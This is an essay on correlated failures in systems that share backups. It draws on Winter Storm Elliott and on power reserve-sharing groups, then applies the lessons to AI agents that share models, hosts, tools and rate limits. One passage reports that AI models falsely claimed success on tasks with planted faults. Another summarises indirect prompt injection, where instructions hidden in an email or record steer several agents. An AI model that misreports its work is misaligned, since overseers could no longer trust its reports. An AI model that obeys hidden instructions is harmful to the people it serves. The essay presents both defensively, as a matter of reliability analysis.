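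The shop should use 50% for f, because f is the chance of failure given need. With a 1% chance of need each night and a loss of $10,000, the shop's own backup is then worth about $50 a night, so it is worth keeping at $20 a night. If f were 2.05%, the backup would be worth only about $2 a night, and the shop would be better off without it.

Ordinary tests are a poor way to find this problem. If the shop ran the 21 tests that satisfied it earlier on random nights, there would be a 65% chance that none fell during a power cut. It would need 228 tests for a 99% chance that at least one did. The shop would learn more, and sooner, by asking each pool where its electricity comes from.

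During a winter storm on 24 December 2022, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, DC, called at 4:23 a.m. for more than 1,000 MW from generators it had assigned to hold reserve. It received 169 MW, or about 17%, whereas such calls had normally brought between 50% and 70% in the previous three years. PJM also estimated at first that its emergency measures had reduced demand by 7,400 MW, but later found that the reduction was only about 3,500 MW. The report of the joint inquiry into the storm by NERC and the US federal energy regulator is part of the record in the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Investigation of Louisville Gas and Electric Company and Kentucky Utilities Company* (2023).

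### Correlation that reliance creates

A storm freezes power stations at the same time whether or not their owners have agreed to share reserves. When the operators rely on each other, they only expose this existing correlation, because they no longer have the reserve that used to hide it. But sharing can also cause simultaneous failures that would otherwise have happened separately or not at all.

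The simplest way is through thinner reserves. In the earlier example, operators A, B and C would hold 900, 600 and 600 MW on their own, but only 300 MW each as a group. Suppose each loses 400 MW on a cold night. On their own, all three could cover the loss. As a group, each would be 100 MW short at the same time and have nothing to lend the others.

A shared coordinator can also spread a mistake. On the morning of 24 December, PJM stopped all exports under its emergency procedures, including power that a company with plants inside PJM's area was due to deliver to two Kentucky utilities. PJM should have let that power through, and it restored the delivery after the utilities contacted it. The Western Power Pool's central computer poses the same risk, since a wrong figure from it could reach 33 balancing areas at once.

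The third way is through the rules themselves, when one member's shortage raises what the others owe. The Western Power Pool has a formula for this. Leaving out adjustments for individual zones, it is

increase for one member = S × (its obligation ÷ all members' obligations)

where S is the shortage, meaning the reserve that the members owe minus the reserve available. If a given fraction of the group's reserve is missing, every member's obligation therefore rises by the same fraction. Suppose the members owe 2,000 MW in total and 800 MW is missing. A member that owes 400 MW must then hold 560.

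The formula also assigns part of the increase to the members that caused the shortage. If members that owe 800 MW can't supply any of it, they are assigned 320 MW of the increase, which they presumably can't supply either. The others add at most 480 MW, so the group is still at least 320 MW short.

The computer can raise a member's obligation within seconds, but starting another generator takes longer. Capacity that the member holds as extra reserve can't serve its own customers. In a storm, the member may have little to spare, so the increase could leave it short too. That would add to the shortage and raise every other member's obligation.

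The pool's rules slow this process. Reserve that a member is using after a sudden loss counts as in use for up to 105 minutes, so an ordinary breakdown shouldn't raise anybody's obligation. But a storm can keep a power station out for days, and after the 105 minutes the missing reserve would probably count as a shortage. Raising obligations to cover a shortage is still defensible, because otherwise the group would have too little reserve for its next large loss, and in a large group each member's share of the increase is usually small.

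In a small group, the extra load on the remaining agents can be very large. The five transfer agents each stand by two nights in five. If two drop out, the other three must each stand by two nights in three. If all five companies are having a bad week, some of those three will probably drop out too.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, was about 2,000 miles wide and covered most of the eastern United States. In Charleston, West Virginia, the temperature fell by 42°F (23°C) in six hours. According to the joint inquiry, sudden failures had put 90,500 MW of generating capacity out of action at the worst moment. Including plants already out of service, more than 127,000 MW was unavailable, or 18% of the capacity planners had expected in the US part of the eastern grid. Operators cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand to keep the grid stable.

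Over the whole storm, mechanical and electrical faults accounted for 41% of the outages, frozen equipment for 31%, and fuel problems for 24%. The cold caused many of the outages in all three categories. Mechanical and electrical faults became more common as the temperature fell. Most of the fuel problems involved natural gas, because wells and pipeline equipment froze just as people were turning up their heating.

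The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that serves about ten million people in and around Tennessee, shared emergency reserves with Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities (LG&E and KU), two Kentucky utilities that run a single balancing area. The main events of 23 December were as follows, in Eastern time.

| Time | TVA | LG&E and KU |
|---|---|---|
| 06:12 | Has lost over 5,000 MW, declares the highest level of emergency and withdraws its part of the shared reserve | Must hold about 710 MW of reserve instead of 243 |
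| 10:15 | Receives 243 MW from the group | Supply the 243 MW |
| 10:31 | Cuts off over 1,500 MW of demand for about two hours | |
| 13:36 | | Declare the highest level of emergency after gas pressure falls, and withdraw their own reserve |
| 14:52 | | Step down one level |
| 15:48 to 16:13 | | Lose 389 MW when equipment freezes at one coal unit and coal freezes at another |
| 16:29 | Supplies 400 MW through the group | Lose a 400 MW import from PJM and ask the group for help |
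| 17:18 | Returns to the highest level of emergency and warns that it will take back the 400 MW | |
| 17:58 | Takes back the 400 MW at 18:00 | Start cutting off customers |

LG&E and KU cut off 317 MW at the peak. Over about four hours, 54,637 customers lost power, for an average of just under an hour each. The temperature in Louisville had been below 0°F (−18°C) that morning.

### What the reserve agreement allowed

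*Post-Hearing Brief of Louisville Gas and Electric Company and Kentucky Utilities Company* (2024) gives the size of the extra obligation. The two utilities normally had to contribute 243 MW to the reserve. After TVA withdrew, they needed about 710 MW to cover the loss of their largest generating unit on their own. TVA's support had let them hold roughly 450 MW less, and they had to replace that amount on the morning when reserves were hardest to find.

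None of this seems to have broken the agreement. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's final order, the utilities said that the group had worked as its agreement provided and that the agreement needed no amendment. They also said that the group was never meant to replace power over longer periods when a member runs short of capacity. LG&E and KU used the same freedom when they withdrew their own reserve at 13:36. TVA could still receive 243 MW after withdrawing its contribution, much as a member of the Western Power Pool can receive help when it can't give any.

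Each member had promised to support the other unless it had a serious emergency of its own. That exception is reasonable, but it makes the promise much less useful in a storm that hits both members than when one member's turbine breaks. LG&E and KU could have known this beforehand because the two systems are neighbours.

The early withdrawal probably contributed little to the evening's cuts. It came almost twelve hours earlier, and by the afternoon TVA had recovered enough to lend 400 MW. After 14:52, LG&E and KU again had their usual 243 MW available for the group, which suggests that the extra obligation had ended by then.

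The loss of the 400 MW at 18:00 mattered more, because it was larger than the 317 MW of customer demand that LG&E and KU cut off. The two utilities learned that they would need the cuts only about forty minutes before the cuts began. Still, taking back the 400 MW helped TVA avoid cutting off its own customers that evening, which it might have had to do if it had kept supplying the power. A penalty for withdrawal could not have provided enough power for both groups of customers, though a longer notice period might have given LG&E and KU time to warn theirs.

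### The dispute over the cause

LG&E and KU blame the gas pipeline for the power cuts. Its pressure fell below the contractual minimum at two of their power stations, and they lost between 688 and 846 MW while customers were without power. They say they had planned for frozen equipment and ordinary breakdowns, but the pipeline had never failed like this before. They argue that without that failure, they would not have had to cut anyone off, and that TVA's withdrawal and the lost imports only made the problem worse.

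The strongest reply is in Metropolitan Housing Coalition et al.'s *Post-Hearing Brief of Joint Intervenors* (2024), filed by four Kentucky non-profit groups. It points out that the utilities had recovered enough by 14:52 to lower their emergency level, even though gas pressure was still a problem. Then the two coal units failed and PJM stopped its export, and the utilities lost about 790 MW in under an hour. When the cuts began, more than 900 MW of coal capacity was unavailable, more than the gas shortfall. A witness for the utilities agreed that the coal failures were closer in time to the cuts.

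Both sides have a case. The lost gas capacity, the coal failures of that afternoon, the import from PJM and the help from TVA each came to more than 317 MW, so restoring any one of them would apparently have prevented the cuts. We therefore can't single out the pipeline, or anything else, by asking whether the cuts would have happened without it.

The Kentucky Public Service Commission called the pipeline one key factor and found that the two frozen coal units had almost certainly contributed. It also found that the utilities had made reasonable efforts to buy power elsewhere and had not wilfully broken the law. In its view, a utility's duty to provide adequate service does not mean that customers will never lose power.

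For anyone who relies on support, the more useful question is which of these failures could have been expected to happen together. The two gas-fired stations shared a pipeline, so they were not really independent sources. Cold weather also froze the coal equipment and strained both PJM and TVA. One large coal unit, however, was mostly out of service through bad luck, because a gearbox had failed before the storm.

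### Where help still came from

LG&E and KU tried other sellers that evening but could not buy any power. Their agreements did not cover emergency purchases from MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, and their bids on a regional electricity exchange failed. The import they had lost from PJM was not a firm commitment, so PJM could stop it when its own supplies ran low. Much of the utilities' apparent support depended on their neighbours having power to spare.

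The four utilities of the Carolinas Reserve Sharing Group fared worse. They all lost generators on the morning of 24 December, when demand was near its peak and neighbouring operators had little power to send them. All four cut power to customers, and their largest cuts added up to more than 2,000 MW. The group could make up for one member's breakdown, but it offered little protection against weather that affected its whole territory.

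PJM narrowly avoided cutting off customers. Five times in two days, it called on an agreement with operators in the north-east that gave it access to up to 1,500 MW. Southern Company, a large utility in the south-east, received emergency power from Florida, where part of the state had escaped the extreme cold. This helped Southern send power on to a utility in South Carolina. In each case, the help came from an operator that was under less strain at the time.

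Metropolitan Housing Coalition et al. conclude that LG&E and KU would have been safer inside a large pool such as PJM or MISO, because bad weather is unlikely to strike all of such a large area at once. LG&E and KU had pointed out that both pools cut their exports during the storm, but both kept their own members supplied. The export cuts are evidence against relying on a large pool from outside, and perhaps even a reason to join one. However, a large pool is not guaranteed to be safe, since almost a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was out of action at 8:00 on 24 December.

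The generators that operators depend on to restart the grid after a complete blackout had the same weakness. These units can start without outside power, but more than 150 of them, with a combined capacity of 19,000 MW, had outages during the storm. If the whole eastern grid had gone down, the cold that caused the blackout would also have slowed the recovery.

### Giving less credit for capacity that fails together

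Planners can allow for some of this. They usually build enough capacity that they expect a shortage on only one day in ten years. They measure a power station's contribution to that goal by its effective load-carrying capability, which is the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that would reduce expected shortages by as much as the station does.

Suppose planners expect ten hours of shortage in a decade. The shortfall is 100 MW in the mildest hour, 200 MW in the next, and so on up to 1,000 MW. Perfectly reliable capacity of 900 MW would prevent nine of the ten shortages. A 1,000 MW gas station that is available 90% of the time, whatever the weather, would also prevent nine on average, so planners credit it with 900 MW.

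But suppose five of the ten hours fall in severe cold, when the station is available only 30% of the time. It then prevents

5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3 = 6

hours on average, and its credit falls to 600 MW. Its average availability over the decade is still about 90%, because ten hours hardly affect the average. In effect, the method replaces the station's overall reliability with its reliability in the hours of need. A second station of the same size, on the same pipeline and failing in exactly the same hours, would earn no credit at all. It would run only when the first station had already prevented the shortage.

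An online shop could treat promised processors in the same way. If a pool promises forty processors and has never failed on a quiet night but often goes down in regional power cuts, the shop should count on fewer than forty. If two pools share a power supply, the shop should count on fewer processors from them together than the sum of what it would count on from each alone.

The credit is only as accurate as the planners' estimate of what happens in rare conditions. LG&E and KU began 23 December with 7,239 MW of capacity, not counting reserves, and a forecast peak of 5,899 MW, an apparently ample margin of 1,340 MW. But demand reached 6,559 MW, and the pipeline that failed had no record of such failures for a model to learn from. Metropolitan Housing Coalition et al. also criticised the utilities' planning models for leaving out the extra breakdowns that extreme weather can cause.

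Better records would help but would not solve the whole problem. The storm was the fifth time in eleven years that cold-weather failures had threatened the grid, so planners had plenty of warning. NERC had published a worst-case estimate of missing capacity for that winter, and the joint inquiry found that the actual amount exceeded it by 32,500 MW. Some of the owners' data about their plants may also be too optimistic. More than three quarters of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures above the limits that the owners had documented for those units.

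A single credit also doesn't show how support fails. The gas station with a credit of 600 MW delivers either 1,000 MW or nothing, so an operator that depends on 600 MW will be badly short on some cold nights. Counting days of shortage has a similar weakness, because a day when a few villages lose power for an hour counts as much as a day when a whole city freezes. This is why the Kentucky Public Service Commission also looks at the expected hours of shortage and the expected unmet demand.

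The method can also go wrong when everyone acts on its results. Suppose two neighbouring operators each have 300 MW to spare on a cold night, and a study finds that each can count on 200 MW from the other. Both then close 200 MW of their own plant to save money. Each now has only 100 MW to spare, but its neighbour is still counting on 200. Planners therefore have to repeat the calculation with the reserves that will remain after everyone has cut back. An agent can do the same only if its providers tell it how much of their own protection they have given up.

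## Shared models, providers and tools among AI agents

Winter Storm Elliott disabled power stations that had different owners and burned different fuels, because the cold reached all of them. AI agents with different names and owners can also fail together when something they all depend on fails, such as a language model or the company whose computers run it. At least six kinds of shared dependence could disable an agent and its backups at the same time.

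| What the agents share | How an agent and its backup fail together | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Both misread the same records | Tests of shared mistakes |
| Models trained on similar data | The same, though less often | Tests of shared mistakes |
| One host | Both lose their model or machines | Records of real outages |
| One tool, payment system or source of facts | Both meet the same fault or believe the same error | Experiments with planted faults |
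| Exposure to one malicious input | Both obey the same hidden instruction | A hacking competition and experiments |
| One rate limit | Too many agents call for help at once | Arithmetic, but no measurements |

None of this evidence measures how often agents failed to deliver help they had promised to other agents. The outage records come closest, because they show failures of real services that other agents may have been relying on. The tests and experiments only suggest that several sources of support could fail at the same time.

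### Copies of one model

An agent may need a backup because it has stopped or because it is getting something wrong. If a transfer agent stops because its machine crashed, a standby that uses the same model on another machine can take over. But if the agent can't resolve two conflicting addresses, a copy of the same model probably can't either.

When n agents make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgement is worth about

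n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. If ρ is 0, ten agents are worth ten, and if ρ is 1, they are worth one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents that used the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%).

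### Different models, same mistakes

Using different models protects against shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, using 130 models and a measure that corrects for accuracy. Today's best models would get many of these questions right, but their remaining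 mistakes may be even more alike.

Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with how companies build models, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes. This matters less to a relying agent than to someone trying to explain the agreement, because the agent gets no help if both backups give the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

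Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of correlated errors, but the evidence is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests it as one reason the forecasting errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. However, two sensible forecasters who both give a 70% chance to something that then doesn't happen will make identical errors, even if they learned from different sources.

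An agent with several backups needs to know how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard calculation from the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proves that two sets of models can have the same pairwise correlations and still differ in how often all of them fail, so comparing backups two at a time isn't enough. Seventeen is a small number, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

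Tests on computer programs come closer to the work that agents do for each other. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same program many times with different models and programming languages. They then ran the 48 versions that passed a first screening on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

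Combining versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Voting removed every failure in 68% of the groups. The other groups still failed on about 416 inputs each, because at least two of their programs were wrong on the same inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain. Using different models therefore helps, but a relying agent shouldn't multiply their failure rates together as if they were independent.

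### When the host stops

Ron and colleagues say their experiment doesn't cover network outages or crashed tools. The evidence for those comes from real incidents. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions disrupted many unrelated apps and websites for hours. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT, Claude and X unavailable to many users at once.

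An outage can also affect a provider's whole range of models. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's status page, which reported errors on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models at the same time. The problem lasted 78 minutes and affected the website, the coding tool and the interface that other companies' agents use. A company that ran its agent on Opus and its standby on Haiku would have had trouble with both.

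Two days later, ChatGPT, its workplace version and the Codex coding service had errors for almost four and a half hours, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Neither incident stopped the service for everyone, and they fell on different days, so an agent with one backup at each company would probably have had a working backup both times.

Using another provider as a backup doesn't always work. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, and *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that some users had trouble with Google's Gemini too. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers had identified no common cause. If each of the three services independently had trouble 2% of the time, all three would be in trouble at once for about four minutes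 a year. At 5%, it would be about an hour. The overlap could therefore have been a coincidence, or users who couldn't reach one service may have switched to the others as backups and overloaded them.

### Shared tools and shared facts

Agents with different models and hosts may still search the same database or pay through the same company. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that such agents belong to a single "fault domain" because they all reason from the same faulty evidence.

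Sharing a payment company is awkward because fallbacks often depend on it. If it goes down, the online shop can't take orders, and its agent can't rent replacement machines from a second pool either. The shop could keep some prepaid credit with the second pool so that its agent can still rent machines.

Agents can also make a tool's fault worse. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with and without planted faults. The models mishandled the fault in about half of the runs that had one, and they falsely claimed success in 40% of those runs, compared with 27% of runs without a fault. When a fault made a model fail a task and the researchers detected mishandling, the model had usually performed an action twice. If one payment system timed out for a hundred agents, many might pay their suppliers twice, and the standby agents that took over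 might pay them again.

False information does far more damage when every agent receives it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, arranged agents in six kinds of team and asked them questions that required facts from several documents. An error in the input shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained one.

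An error that starts with one agent can still spread if the others trust that agent. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents built with six common software frameworks, planting an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work. How far an error spread depended greatly on which agent had it first. In one framework, an error planted in the supervising agent reached the whole team, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of it.

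Agents may be less likely to pass on an error that isn't in their instructions. But a standby that takes over a transfer has to read the crashed agent's notes, which can contain an error. Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks claims before one agent passes them to another, and it kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. A standby could check the notes against the database before it continues.

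### One message that works on many agents

An attacker can choose when to exploit a weakness that several agents share. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which a group of 63 almost identical attacks worked across nine models and 21 of 41 target behaviours. The researchers picked out this group afterwards, so it shows what is possible rather than what is typical. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks designed for one model also worked against others, to the extent that the models had a similar structure.

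Takeovers make a shared weakness more dangerous, because a standby resumes where the first agent stopped. If the first agent stopped because customer record 4,012 contained a hidden instruction, the standby will read that record first. It should set the record aside for a person to review and continue with the next one. A standby that runs a different model gives some protection, but it would be unwise to rely on that alone.

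### When everyone calls at once

Model suppliers usually limit how many requests an account can make per minute. Suppose forty standby agents share an account that allows 400 requests a minute, and each takeover needs 20 requests a minute for ten minutes. Each standby would pass if tested alone. But if a faulty database stops forty transfers at once, the standbys need 800 requests a minute, twice the limit, even though they and their supplier are working properly.

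Staggered calls make better use of the limit. If twenty standbys start at once and the other twenty wait ten minutes, half the transfers finish after ten minutes and the rest after twenty. If all forty start together at half speed, none finishes before twenty minutes, and retries of refused requests may delay them further. The agents should agree on the order beforehand, with the most urgent transfers first. But if every transfer has to finish within ten minutes, half will be late whatever the order, so the group needs a second account with its own limit, preferably at another supplier.

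### Three backups, two of them alike

Suppose a company's agent moves customer records overnight and has three backups. Two use the same model and host as the agent, and the third uses a different model on a different host. After an ordinary crash, each backup fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. If that were true after every kind of failure, all three would fail together 0.1% of the time.

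Suppose the agent needs help for the following reasons. All the figures are invented, including the 40%, which accounts for mistakes that different models share.

| Why the agent needs help | Share of cases | Both similar backups fail | Different backup fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own machine crashes | 50% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| The host goes down | 30% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
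| The model can't handle some records | 20% | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The chance that all three fail is therefore

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.11

or 11%, about 110 times the figure for independent failures. Dropping one of the similar backups would raise it only to 11.5%, but dropping the different one would raise it to just over 50%.

How often the backups fail together affects how much protection the company should keep. Suppose the agent needs help on 2% of nights, a failed transfer costs $10,000, and a person on call who can always finish the job costs $20 a night. If the backups failed together only 0.1% of the time, the person would prevent an average loss of 20 cents a night. At 11%, the person prevents an average loss of $22 a night, so the company should keep them on call.

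The company could also move one of the similar backups to a third host without changing its model. All three would then fail together 8.35% of the time, and the person on call would be worth only $16.70. Almost all the remaining risk comes from records that the models can't handle, so more hosts would hardly help.

The order of calls also matters, and changing it costs nothing. If the company doesn't know why its agent stopped, it should call the different backup first, because that backup has an 84% chance of succeeding, compared with only 45% for a similar one.

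### Does diversity bring in weaker providers?

A company that insists on different providers may have to accept worse ones. In the example, this would still be worthwhile, because even if the backup on the third host failed 30% of the time instead of 10%, all three would fail together in about 9% of cases, fewer than the original 11%.

The case for diversity is weaker when one agent checks another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

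p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% and ρ is 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. If the company replaces one model with an equally accurate one from another family, ρ might fall to 0.26 and the share that both accept to 3.3%. But if the new model accepts 15% of false claims, both accept 4.3% even with ρ at 0.26, which is no improvement on the original pair.

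Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice when they used the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to judge claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' activity, that share rose slightly. Individual pairs accepted between 0.5% and 29% of false claims, so a company would do better to test particular pairs than to choose them by family.

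Other results also support choosing models for quality. In simulated hiring by Kim and colleagues, firms did best when they used recent, accurate models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one, but that when quality was equal, a diverse group did better than repeated answers from one model. But a relying agent has a different problem, because its best model may be the one that has just failed.

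Each new provider also brings its own access keys, data formats and security holes. A weak backup that just stops working does little harm, but one that corrupts the database leaves the company worse off than if it had no backup. The company should test what happens when a new backup fails, as well as how often it fails.

### Is one good provider safer than several poor ones?

A single reliable host can be safer than several less reliable ones. Suppose one host is down 0.1% of the time, and three cheaper ones are each down 2% of the time. If a job has to pass through all three cheaper hosts, at least one of them will be down 5.9% of the time, which is much worse than using the single host. If any one of the three can do the whole job and they fail independently, all three will be down together for only about four minutes a year, so they are safer than the single host. But if a network fault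 stops all three at once 0.2% of the time, the single host is safer.

The best choice for one agent may be bad for a group that shares backups. Suppose 100 agents share four standbys that run elsewhere. If all 100 use a host that is down 0.1% of the time, 96 of them will be down with no standby for almost nine hours a year. If they use 100 different hosts that are each down 0.5% of the time, independently, more than four agents will be down at once for less than an hour and a half a year. An agent that considered only its own downtime would still be right to prefer the more reliable host, so the group may need a rule for choosing hosts.

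### Limits on shared dependence

For agents, the most severe single contingency may be the loss of a host rather than of one agent. If four of the five transfer agents use the same host, losing it would stop four transfers, and two agents on standby won't be enough, especially if they use that host too. The group can keep more agents on standby, or allow at most two members per host, which would spread the five over at least three hosts.

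An agent can set its own cap based on the minimum it needs. If the online shop counts on forty processors and needs at least twenty, it should take no more than twenty from pools that share a host. If that host fails, the shop can still run its checkout and product pages, as long as the other pools provide the processors they promised.

Caps are useless if agents count the wrong thing, because two pools with different names may rent from one cloud company. Providers should therefore disclose:

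- the model and version they use;
- the host and region;
- the tools and payment companies they depend on;
- the account whose rate limit applies.

They should also report any changes, though some won't know all of this about their own suppliers. Like the register of promises, this list would help attackers, so a trusted operator could keep it private and tell each agent only which of its backups overlap.

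Disclosure can't reveal everything models have in common. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that an audit should measure how models' behaviour is related and check the result against real failures. The group could start by giving all its agents the same difficult records and counting the records on which they all fail.

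A joint stress test would look for shared outages in a similar way. The companies could block every agent's access to one host for an hour, on a copy of the data, and see which promises still hold. The block is worth combining with other problems, such as a faulty tool or a poisoned record. In the tests with planted hazards described earlier, 18.9% of models' failures under several simultaneous hazards never occurred when the models faced the same hazards one at a time. But a stress test doesn't show how often a host will fail, and it can miss dependencies that the block doesn't affect, such as reliance on a payment company. It also needs the companies' cooperation, and Reid and colleagues warn that some failures between agents are beyond any single organisation's controls.

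Since no group will find every shared dependency, each agent should keep some backup outside the shared system. This could be an open-weight model on the company's own machine, or an ordinary program that handles only simple records. The backup will probably be slower and less capable, and it can become outdated if nobody uses it. The company should test it with the usual host, model and payment system all switched off. The engineer on call also needs a way to log in that doesn't depend on the usual host, or she won't be able to help during a host outage.
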